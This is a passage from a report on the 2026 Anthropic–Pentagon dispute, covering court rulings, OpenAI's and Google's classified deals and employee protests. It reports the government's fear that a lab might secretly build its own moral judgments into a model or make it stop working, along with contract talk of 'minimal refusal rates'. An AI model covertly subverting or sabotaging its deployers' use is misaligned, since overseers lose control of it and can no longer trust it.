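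Michael's main example was the Anthropic executive's question about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president. He wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. But the company gave the court news reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

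These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic and Judge Lin both accepted it could do. But the arguments are much weaker evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The Pentagon had used Claude under the same two restrictions since 2024 and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government also did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not control installed models remotely.

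The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly build its own moral judgments into a future version. Any lab could do that regardless of its contract, so the Pentagon would face the same risk with OpenAI or Google. An "any lawful use" clause would establish who had the right to decide how the model was used, but it would not make a hidden change easier to detect.

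Other agencies acted as though they trusted the company. In April Anthropic gave the government access to Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. The California case also challenged the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted. Lin suspended all these measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

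The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during a war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness".

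Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found for Anthropic on most of its claims and called the broad measures against it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under a provision from 2010 | The designation under a procurement security law from 2018 |
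| Legal meaning of a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential |
| Anthropic's right to respond | The government had to hear the company first | Hearing it afterward was enough |
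| Result | Anthropic won, and the designation fell | The Pentagon won, and the designation stands |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Bot Mutiny reported that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older provision, because the 2018 law is broader. The majority held that the definition in the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and was willing to assume that the company had noble intentions. Anthropic's evidence that it had no remote "kill switch" did not help its case, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape how each one behaved.

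The courts disagreed about the government's motives. Lin thought the timing suggested retaliation for Anthropic's advocacy. The restrictions had been in place for two years, Hegseth first threatened a designation after the argument became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. Hegseth's and Trump's posts attacked the company's ideology as well as its terms. The appeals judges found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy. They were reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, so they did not have to decide what had motivated the president's post or the ban on contractors. Lin's explanation seems more convincing for those two measures, which did nothing to get the Pentagon a better contract.

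Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought that "manipulate", which the law lists beside words such as "sabotage", meant something deceptive and subversive, and that the law was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, employees who ask their lab to hold a red line are asking it to risk that designation, which could cost it much more than one contract.

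On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

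### Anthropic's own staff

Little is known about what Anthropic's employees thought of the refusal. The people who spoke under their own names in the court record were executives making the company's case: Amodei, Heck and Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector. Amodei's memo to staff about the dispute leaked in early March, but it does not show how they reacted.

No staff letter for or against the refusal is publicly known, nor is any resignation over it. The most likely explanation is that staff agreed with it, since many of them joined Anthropic because it promised caution, and here it was giving up revenue to keep a promise. An employee who publicly backed the Pentagon would also have been siding with a president who had just called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". These explanations are inferences, but support from employees of Anthropic's competitors is well documented.

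### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By the 27 February deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which some accounts wrongly attribute to Anthropic's staff. The signatories addressed their own leaders because the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies too, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would yield. In a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), they argued that this could succeed only "if none of us know where the others stand". Suppose Google's executives would prefer to keep both red lines but expect OpenAI to sign. If Google refused, it would lose the contract and the Pentagon would get a comparable model anyway, so Google might as well sign. OpenAI's executives could reason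 the same way about Google, and both companies could end up with terms that neither wanted. The signatories hoped to prevent this by showing openly that people at both companies objected.

Heck's account of the meeting on 24 February supports the signatories' description of the Pentagon's tactics. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised its concerns, while the letter asked Google and OpenAI to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands. Employees outside the negotiations could not tell whether the signatories were mistaken about their employers' positions or Hegseth was exaggerating how compliant the other labs were.

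The letter's demand was narrower than that of the Maven protesters, who had wanted Google out of "the business of war". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* quotes the request that the two companies "put aside their differences" and refuse permission for two uses, domestic mass surveillance and killing people autonomously without human oversight. Someone who was happy to sell the Pentagon software for logistics, intelligence analysis or even human-approved targeting could sign the letter.

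At first, about 225 people had signed, 175 of them at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gave 573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI on 28 February. By a Monday morning, probably 2 March, there were 691 and 96, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March, without a split by company. The organizers verified that signatories were current employees but let them remain publicly anonymous, which probably led more people to sign.

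Most of the signatures came from Google, a far larger company than OpenAI, but its 691 signers were less than half a percent of its workforce. OpenAI's count nearly doubled in the first days, then rose by only three while Google's rose by 118. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal on the evening of 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Everyone at OpenAI who wanted to sign may already have done so, or others may have seen little point in asking their leaders to refuse a deal the company had just made.

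That deal exposed the plan's weakness, since the signatures showed each company what some of the other's employees wanted but did not bind either company's executives. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, including xAI, which accepted "any lawful use" terms that winter. For the letter to work, the leaders of several labs would have had to commit to refusing together, and none of them is known to have tried.

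### The coalitions at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Worker coalitions at Amazon, Google and Microsoft issued a separate statement the same week. They said executives "must reject the Pentagon's advances" and tell staff about contracts with other agencies they called repressive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. They named the Department of Homeland Security and its border and immigration enforcement agencies.

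The coalitions objected to the Pentagon as a customer, while the signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" objected to two uses and said nothing against the rest of the Pentagon's business. The coalitions also included workers at Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud services had made Claude and GPT-4 available to the government. Employees at either company could object to providing the infrastructure even if a lab elsewhere had set the rules for the model. But a statement by organized groups is weaker evidence of what individual employees thought than a letter with verified signatories.

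### The amicus brief

Within hours of Anthropic's lawsuits on 9 March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief, a submission to inform the court from people outside the case. MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026) counted 37 engineers, scientists and researchers, while Lin's August order cites 38. The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. More than 100 Google AI employees had separately asked him to back the same red lines at Google.

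They signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit either company. The AI for Democracy Action Lab at the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed it for them, according to the nonprofit's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach*.

The employees called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power". They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness and discourage the people who best understand the technology from discussing its dangers openly. They also defended Anthropic's technical judgment. In a passage quoted by Newswav, they wrote that even the best current models can't be trusted to select and kill people without human control, and that mass surveillance of Americans should be off limits too.

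This last argument is more credible coming from employees of rival labs than from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying that its restrictions reflected the limits of the technology. The employees had no such interest, and they knew from their own work how often these models fail. Their expertise matters less on surveillance, where the main question is what a government should be allowed to do with a model that works.

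In at least one respect, the brief was also easier to sign than a demand on one's employer. Its signatories were asking a judge to restrain the government, which a senior executive at Google could do without saying what Google should sell. But they gave their names while the administration was punishing a company for its public stance.

The employees probably had little effect on the litigation. Lin cited their brief to support her finding that the government's measures would discourage others from speaking, but the government had not disputed that point. The employees also filed in the D.C. Circuit in March and April, alongside former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations, but Anthropic lost there.

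## OpenAI's classified deal and its staff's objections, 2026

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, while its employees were still adding their names to the letter supporting Anthropic's red lines. Over the next few days its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that he had rushed the deal and got the Pentagon to tighten the wording on surveillance, but he kept the deal. OpenAI's leaders had reason to expect objections, since they had just spent months considering whether staff would accept a much smaller step.

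### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

On 9 February OpenAI announced that it would offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Citing people briefed on the matter, Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company had spent months considering whether employees would accept this. The difficulty was the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", which would leave OpenAI unable to act on its staff's moral or technical objections.

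OpenAI accepted the clause but offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, which might still refuse some lawful requests. Google and xAI had accepted the clause earlier and had also removed some of their models' restrictions. ChatGPT's refusals gave a worried employee some reassurance, but they came from the model's training, which OpenAI could later change.

One person familiar with the deliberations told Albergotti that some employees favored the deployment because they did not want to give xAI's Grok an advantage. Someone could hold this view without being enthusiastic about defense work. They would have to believe that the Pentagon will use some company's model whatever OpenAI does, and that OpenAI's would do less harm than Grok.

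The account comes from unnamed people, and nobody has said how OpenAI's leaders gauged staff opinion. Still, it is the best evidence that the leaders considered staff opinion before agreeing to military work. For the Anduril partnership, there is evidence only that they answered objections afterward.

The same week, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was using OpenAI's openly available models in a drone swarm trial. An OpenAI spokesperson said on 12 February that this use would have to comply with the company's usage policy. The model's role was to turn speech into digital commands. Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out that the policy could be read as allowing or forbidding this, depending on whether one considers the model separately from the weapon system around it.

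### From the staff memo to the announcement

Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum on 24 February. The next day, Altman contacted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. Within another 24 hours they had a framework in which OpenAI accepted "all lawful use", according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

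On the evening of Thursday 26 February, Altman wrote to staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". In the memo, quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had long opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and wanted humans to stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He also wrote that the company would see whether it could reach a deal for classified work. He would meet the safety teams on Friday "before we decide what to do" and hold an all-hands meeting as soon as he could.

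Altman told staff about the negotiations in the memo, although Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* presents them as emerging after he had sided with Anthropic. But if the Times has the dates right, he made the talks sound less advanced than they were.

Altman also wrote that he would ask for a contract covering all uses except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. Anthropic had wanted to rule out some surveillance that the law allowed. A careful reader might have noticed this difference, but most would have needed more explanation. Shoker cites the message as a poor example of candor because it "leaves ample room for guesswork".

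Altman also supported Anthropic in public on Friday 27 February. "I mostly trust them as a company," he said, adding that he thought Anthropic really did care about safety (OPB, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, 2026).

The all-hands meeting took place that afternoon, just after Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, drew on a person who was there and on a summary of the meeting. Altman told staff that an agreement was emerging and described what the government was willing to accept:

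- OpenAI would build and control its own "safety stack", the technical, policy and human controls between the model and its users.
- If the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.
- OpenAI would choose which models to deploy, and would run them only in the cloud, not on equipment such as drones or aircraft.
- The contract would include OpenAI's red lines on autonomous weapons, mass domestic surveillance and critical decisions.

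Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security policy and government national security work, also spoke. One of them said that Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down because Amodei had offended Pentagon leaders, partly through his blog posts. This made the difference between the companies sound like one of manners, but their terms also differed. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* cites a source who said that the restrictions in OpenAI's agreement reflected existing law and Pentagon policy and were not meant to create new legal standards.

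Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leaders. The leaders worried that AI-driven surveillance could threaten democracy, but accepted the claim that national security officers "can't do their jobs" without spying abroad. OpenAI's red line therefore covered only domestic surveillance.

A few hours after the meeting, Altman announced the agreement on X. Staff outside the safety teams had almost no time to respond to the terms before the company committed to them.

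### The backlash and the amendment

On 28 February OpenAI published excerpts of the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. But the first sentence of the excerpts lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on keeping powerful models aligned with human intentions, criticized his employer on X for accepting that term and then adding what he called "window dressing".

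Altman answered questions on X that evening. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Altman conceded the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". Altman said he had moved quickly to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and he opposed the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Kahn thought some of the executives' posts that weekend were aimed at OpenAI's own employees.

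When critics asked about the commercially sold data that Amodei had warned about, Mulligan acknowledged a gap in protection: "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets." She said the contract did prohibit mass domestic surveillance, but its published wording on surveillance mentioned only "private information".

By Monday 2 March activists had chalked questions such as "Where are your redlines?" on the sidewalk outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices. That morning Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, wrote on X that he personally did not "think this deal was worth it". The post drew nearly 500,000 views.

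Later that day Altman told employees in an internal post, which he then shared on X, that the company had been working with the Pentagon on additions to the contract. He had approached Michael to rework it, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new wording bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and states that the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. Altman added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services unless the contract was changed again.

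By Monday, three days after the original announcement, the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. That speed suggests that OpenAI could have asked for it before making the deal public. A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". It is at least as reasonable to conclude that the Pentagon could accept such an explicit limit when it came from OpenAI.

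Altman wrote in the same post that OpenAI had been "genuinely trying to de-escalate things", but he thought the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He apologized for the haste and the poor communication, but still thought OpenAI should have made a deal.

### "You do not get to make operational decisions"

On Tuesday 3 March Altman held another all-hands meeting, his first chance to take questions from staff since the announcement. He repeated that rushing the deal out had been a mistake. He also said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI on what the technology could do, but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said, according to a person familiar with the meeting cited in *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

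An employee might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." The United States had begun bombing Iran hours after OpenAI announced its deal.

Altman's position is consistent with a contract that bans some kinds of use and leaves individual operations to the government. Anthropic had said much the same, and never claimed a right to approve particular missions. But neither company's red lines addressed the objections of employees who opposed the wars themselves. An employee who opposed the strike on Iran could not expect OpenAI to withhold its model from the next strike, as long as the Pentagon kept to the contract.

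Altman also used the argument about competitors that some staff had made before the GenAI.mil decision. According to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, he said another company, which he suggested would be xAI, might tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". He hoped that OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". That would give OpenAI some bargaining power, but only while its models were clearly better than those of less restrictive suppliers.

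At the same meeting, he told staff that the company was exploring a deal to deploy its technology on NATO networks. He evidently did not think the backlash was a reason to stop seeking defense customers.

### How staff opinion divided

Nearly all of the 96 OpenAI employees who signed the open letter signed it by the day after the deal, so the total cannot measure how many thought OpenAI's own contract had broken the red lines.

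Many employees, including vice presidents and department heads, signed a second letter that asked the Pentagon to withdraw Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo*. Altman had taken the same position, so employees could sign the letter without opposing OpenAI's leadership or the deal.

Employees who objected under their own names mostly criticized the deal's wording and haste. Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, said the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar. He backed the revised version, but he did not want the public to have to trust AI labs or intelligence agencies. He thought democratic institutions should close the remaining gaps before those agencies got access, and he planned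 to become more involved in OpenAI's policy work.

Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted independent lawyers to analyze the new language. She then reposted analyses from both sides, one of which called it "weasel language". Other employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their conclusions with concerned colleagues, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Most staff could not see the contract or judge its legal terms, and an outside lawyer would have had less reason to reassure them.

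A current employee told CNN anonymously that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. The employee said many also saw a need to support the government in its competition with China but thought OpenAI had rushed a very important contract. Some staff were irritated because they felt observers were treating Anthropic as heroic after paying little attention to its years of work with the Pentagon and Palantir.

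Boaz Barak, who works on alignment and safety at OpenAI, gave the most detailed defense by a researcher. He had joined the executives in answering questions that weekend, and said his impression was that people at Anthropic "had unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff". On 3 March he set out his own views in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory.

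Barak wrote that he would prefer OpenAI to work on science, health care and education before anything related to weapons or spying, and that if someone had to do such work, he would rather it were another company. But he was glad that the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for the time being. He thought it was too soon to "declare victory" and saw the real test as whether OpenAI could build safeguards and monitor how the military used its models.

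He gave the company less credit for its other red line, the contract's ban on using OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. He was happy with the ban, but doubted that anyone would have put a large model running in the cloud in charge of an armed drone. Such drones need to work when an enemy jams their communications, so the model has to be on board. He was more concerned that the military might eventually use OpenAI's models to help people select targets, which the contract did not forbid. He wanted very extensive testing before that happened.

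Barak was defending his employer, but his preference for other work makes his support more credible than an executive's. His argument relies heavily on OpenAI's monitoring, which outsiders cannot inspect and which nobody had yet tried on this contract.

Shoker thought employees lacked the information to settle these questions. Several people at frontier labs had asked her whether "lawful purposes" was a strong enough protection against misuse. She wrote that the answer was always going to be "it depends," and that they had to decide whether they trusted their leaders to respond well if something went wrong. She was also skeptical of OpenAI's promise that its technology would not "direct" autonomous weapons. She expected the company to allow its models in such weapon systems as long as they did some other job.

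### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had joined OpenAI in November 2024 to lead its robotics and consumer hardware work, announced on 7 March that she had resigned. "AI has an important role in national security," she wrote in a post quoted by Michigan Public. But she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got".

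Kalinowski wrote in a second post that OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails. She called this "a governance concern first and foremost", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal*. She also said that she deeply respected Altman and was proud of what the team had built.

Kalinowski did not object to military use as such. She joined OpenAI ten months after it dropped its ban on military use, and she stayed through the Anduril partnership. Some coverage made her sound more opposed to military work than she was. AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026), for example, describes the deal she left over as one allowing the technology's use "for war and domestic surveillance".

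She resigned five days after Altman announced the amendment. Its new wording could address a complaint about surveillance, but not her objection that the company had made the decision too quickly. OpenAI replied that the agreement offered "a workable path" for responsible national security work and that it would keep discussing the issues with employees and others.

No one else is publicly known to have resigned explicitly over the February deal. *AI Research chief leaves OpenAI as Altman battles Pentagon fallout* (Bovenizer, 2026) reported another senior departure on 4 March, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the deal caused it.

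### What the pressure changed

Concern about staff probably slowed the GenAI.mil decision, though the deliberations could have had other causes too. It did not slow the February deal. Altman met with staff first, as he had promised, but the announcement came a few hours later, which was hardly enough time for a serious objection to change anything.

The amendment is the clearest change that followed the protests, and employees seem to deserve part of the credit. Altman first explained it in a message to his staff, and it addressed the gap that Brown and others had complained about. But OpenAI was also under pressure from outside the company. Users were switching to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store, and outside lawyers were criticizing the contract.

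OpenAI also disclosed more about this deal than about its Anduril partnership, for which it published none of the contract. It released excerpts within a day and the new surveillance language two days later. According to Barak, its leaders also promised to announce publicly if they began working with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. OpenAI said government rules kept it from publishing the whole classified contract. Such rules would not necessarily have prevented a lawyer with a security clearance from reviewing it on behalf of staff, but no such review is publicly known.

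Despite the pressure, the deal still permitted use for "all lawful purposes", and the amendment did not change the wording on autonomous weapons. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the surveillance language "a significant improvement", but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons or claim to. Employees also gained no say over particular operations, as Altman had told them on 3 March.

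### The rest of 2026

OpenAI continued to describe its limits in the same terms. In June it restated its three red lines in a reply to Amnesty International (2026), and in July it published its National Security Principles, which it had prepared with the help of staff listening sessions. The sessions gave employees a part in setting general rules months after the company signed its most disputed contract.

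In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It went live on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). There is no sign that staff objections caused the delay.

In September a new dispute arose over what OpenAI had agreed to in February. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described documents the outlet obtained by suing for the Pentagon's AI contracts. One was an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract that called for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document dated 6 February, three days before the GenAI.mil announcement, both sides signed off on an expanded version with the same number.

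OpenAI said the text was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the final contract did not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon also denied that the phrase appeared in any active contract with OpenAI, but did not produce the correct document at the time.

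Altman had presented the model's refusals to staff as an important protection. OpenAI either resisted the Pentagon over those refusals, as it says, or misled staff about that protection. The documents released so far do not show which is true. The contract for classified networks that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but the Pentagon blacked out all the text beneath it. There was still no public copy of the full agreement in November, when OpenAI hired the former Army secretary Dan Driscoll as a national security adviser.

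## Google's classified deal, the staff letters and the resignations, 2026

Google's employees had two months' warning of their company's classified deal, while OpenAI's had only a few hours between hearing the terms of theirs and seeing it announced. Google was already negotiating with the Pentagon when OpenAI signed on 27 February. Over the next two months, some Google employees petitioned the company's chief scientist, lobbied its executives and wrote to Pichai. Google still signed on 27 April, and by October several people had resigned over its military work.

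Much of what is publicly known about the campaign comes from Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who organized part of it. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* gives a dated account of what he did. Turner quotes private conversations only with permission and warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of them. Press reports confirm that the petition and the later letter existed, but Turner is the only source for what executives and managers told him.

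### The petition to Jeff Dean

Turner's campaign was originally about immigration enforcement. After federal officers killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. He thought another mass petition would fail, because Google had already ignored a large one on the subject. He doubted the company would care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit. But he believed AI labs depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he looked for one who might be willing to pressure Pichai.

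He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models, who had publicly criticized the immigration agents. According to Turner, Dean answered his message on 9 February by suggesting that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. None of the three replied. Dean agreed to have lunch with him in March.

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic gave Turner a more urgent goal. On 26 February he posted in DeepMind's internal channel for current events, urging the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organizing directly through its large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately about a petition to Dean.

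More than 100 Google AI employees had signed the petition when The New York Times reported it, according to The Decoder. Turner says it reached about 250 signatures within a day or two. The signatories asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed two red lines: the use of Google's models for surveillance of American citizens, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*. Google could have met this demand and still sold the Pentagon a great deal, though Firstpost's headline makes it sound like a demand to avoid the military altogether.

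The organizers deliberately kept the demand small. In a footnote that The New York Times also reported, they wrote that many signatories opposed "warrantless surveillance of any citizens of the world", but that the organizers had left this out to improve their chances. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some of its staff would have been asking for a protection that did not cover them. Turner now regrets the omission and thinks the organizers conceded something they wanted before any negotiation.

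### Turner's approaches to executives

Turner says that throughout March senior managers told him not to worry, because Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo arguing that they would sign one, citing Google's many government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying with the authorities when less was at stake. As far as he could tell, he persuaded none of the managers he showed it to.

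Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports the same assurances but attributes them to one unnamed DeepMind researcher. That researcher could be Turner, so the article may not be an independent source.

If managers did say this, little public evidence supported them. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract within 180 days, and Google had already accepted such terms for unclassified work. On 10 March, Emil Michael said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". To avoid the clause, Google would have had to walk away or get the Pentagon to make an exception to its rule. The managers may have sincerely expected one of these outcomes, but nobody has produced evidence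 that Google's negotiators did.

Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March. He had used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for contract limits and internal oversight, and he suggested that Dean lead the group that would review contracts. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner does not disclose the rest of the conversation.

Turner had hoped that Dean would tell Pichai he could not stay if Google signed. Several senior employees had signaled that they would back Dean if he did, Turner writes, but Turner did not ask them to threaten to resign together. He expected that Google could break up such a group by offering a few members large retention bonuses, and that the others would then stop trusting one another to leave.

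Dean had already taken a public position eight days earlier, when he signed the amicus brief for Anthropic at Turner's request. Nobody has reported what he said to Pichai about Google's own deal. Turner infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean never threatened to leave. Turner may be right, but Dean could also have made the threat and still not won the limits, since the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over similar ones.

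On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they did not answer until he wrote again, and one then referred him to more junior colleagues. Those colleagues liked the proposal but said a response would take months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions and got no reply. He says there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

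He had no more success with prominent researchers outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, for a statement supporting Anthropic, and Bengio's office declined. He also approached Stuart Russell, who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons and leads the steering committee of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Russell told the audience that the association would try to poll its members on supporting Anthropic, if there was time. Turner says no poll or statement followed, though Google did not sign for another two months.

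### Some Pentagon officials' doubts about Google

The campaigners did affect the Pentagon's side of the negotiation. On 18 March, in a passage Turner reproduces, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the talks said this was because Google had dropped a military contract in 2018 after its employees protested. A former official said the Google signatures on the amicus brief had added to the concern. Some in the administration feared that Google might agree to broad military use and then back out.

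These sources are anonymous, but their account is good evidence that the Maven protest still mattered eight years later. Some officials still did not fully trust Google, even though it had since deleted its weapons pledge, fired protesters and supplied Gemini to GenAI.mil. Google filed nothing in support of Anthropic, but its employees' signatures counted against it because they reminded officials of the earlier protest.

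Turner goes somewhat further, writing that the negotiations "hit a snag" partly because of the brief. He takes some credit for this because he recruited Dean and several other signatories. The passage he reproduces describes reluctance among officials but not a stall in the talks, and the two sides reached an agreement less than six weeks after the passage appeared.

The officials' doubts may even have made it harder for employees to get what they wanted. A supplier with a reputation for backing out has a reason to prove itself reliable, and an obvious way to do that is to accept the customer's standard terms. There is no evidence on whether Google's negotiators thought this way.

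### The letter and the contract of 27 April

On Monday 27 April, Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse to make the company's AI available for classified work. Their request went much further than the petition to Dean. The signatories wanted AI to benefit humanity and not to be used in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways", according to Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026). They wrote that their concern included autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but went beyond them.

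The signatories opposed all classified work because Google would have no way to enforce a narrower limit there. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* quotes their conclusion that the "only way to guarantee" that Google did not become associated with such harms was to reject all classified workloads. This would also have ruled out harmless uses, such as summarizing secret maintenance records, but the signatories evidently preferred a rule Google could apply without trusting its customer.

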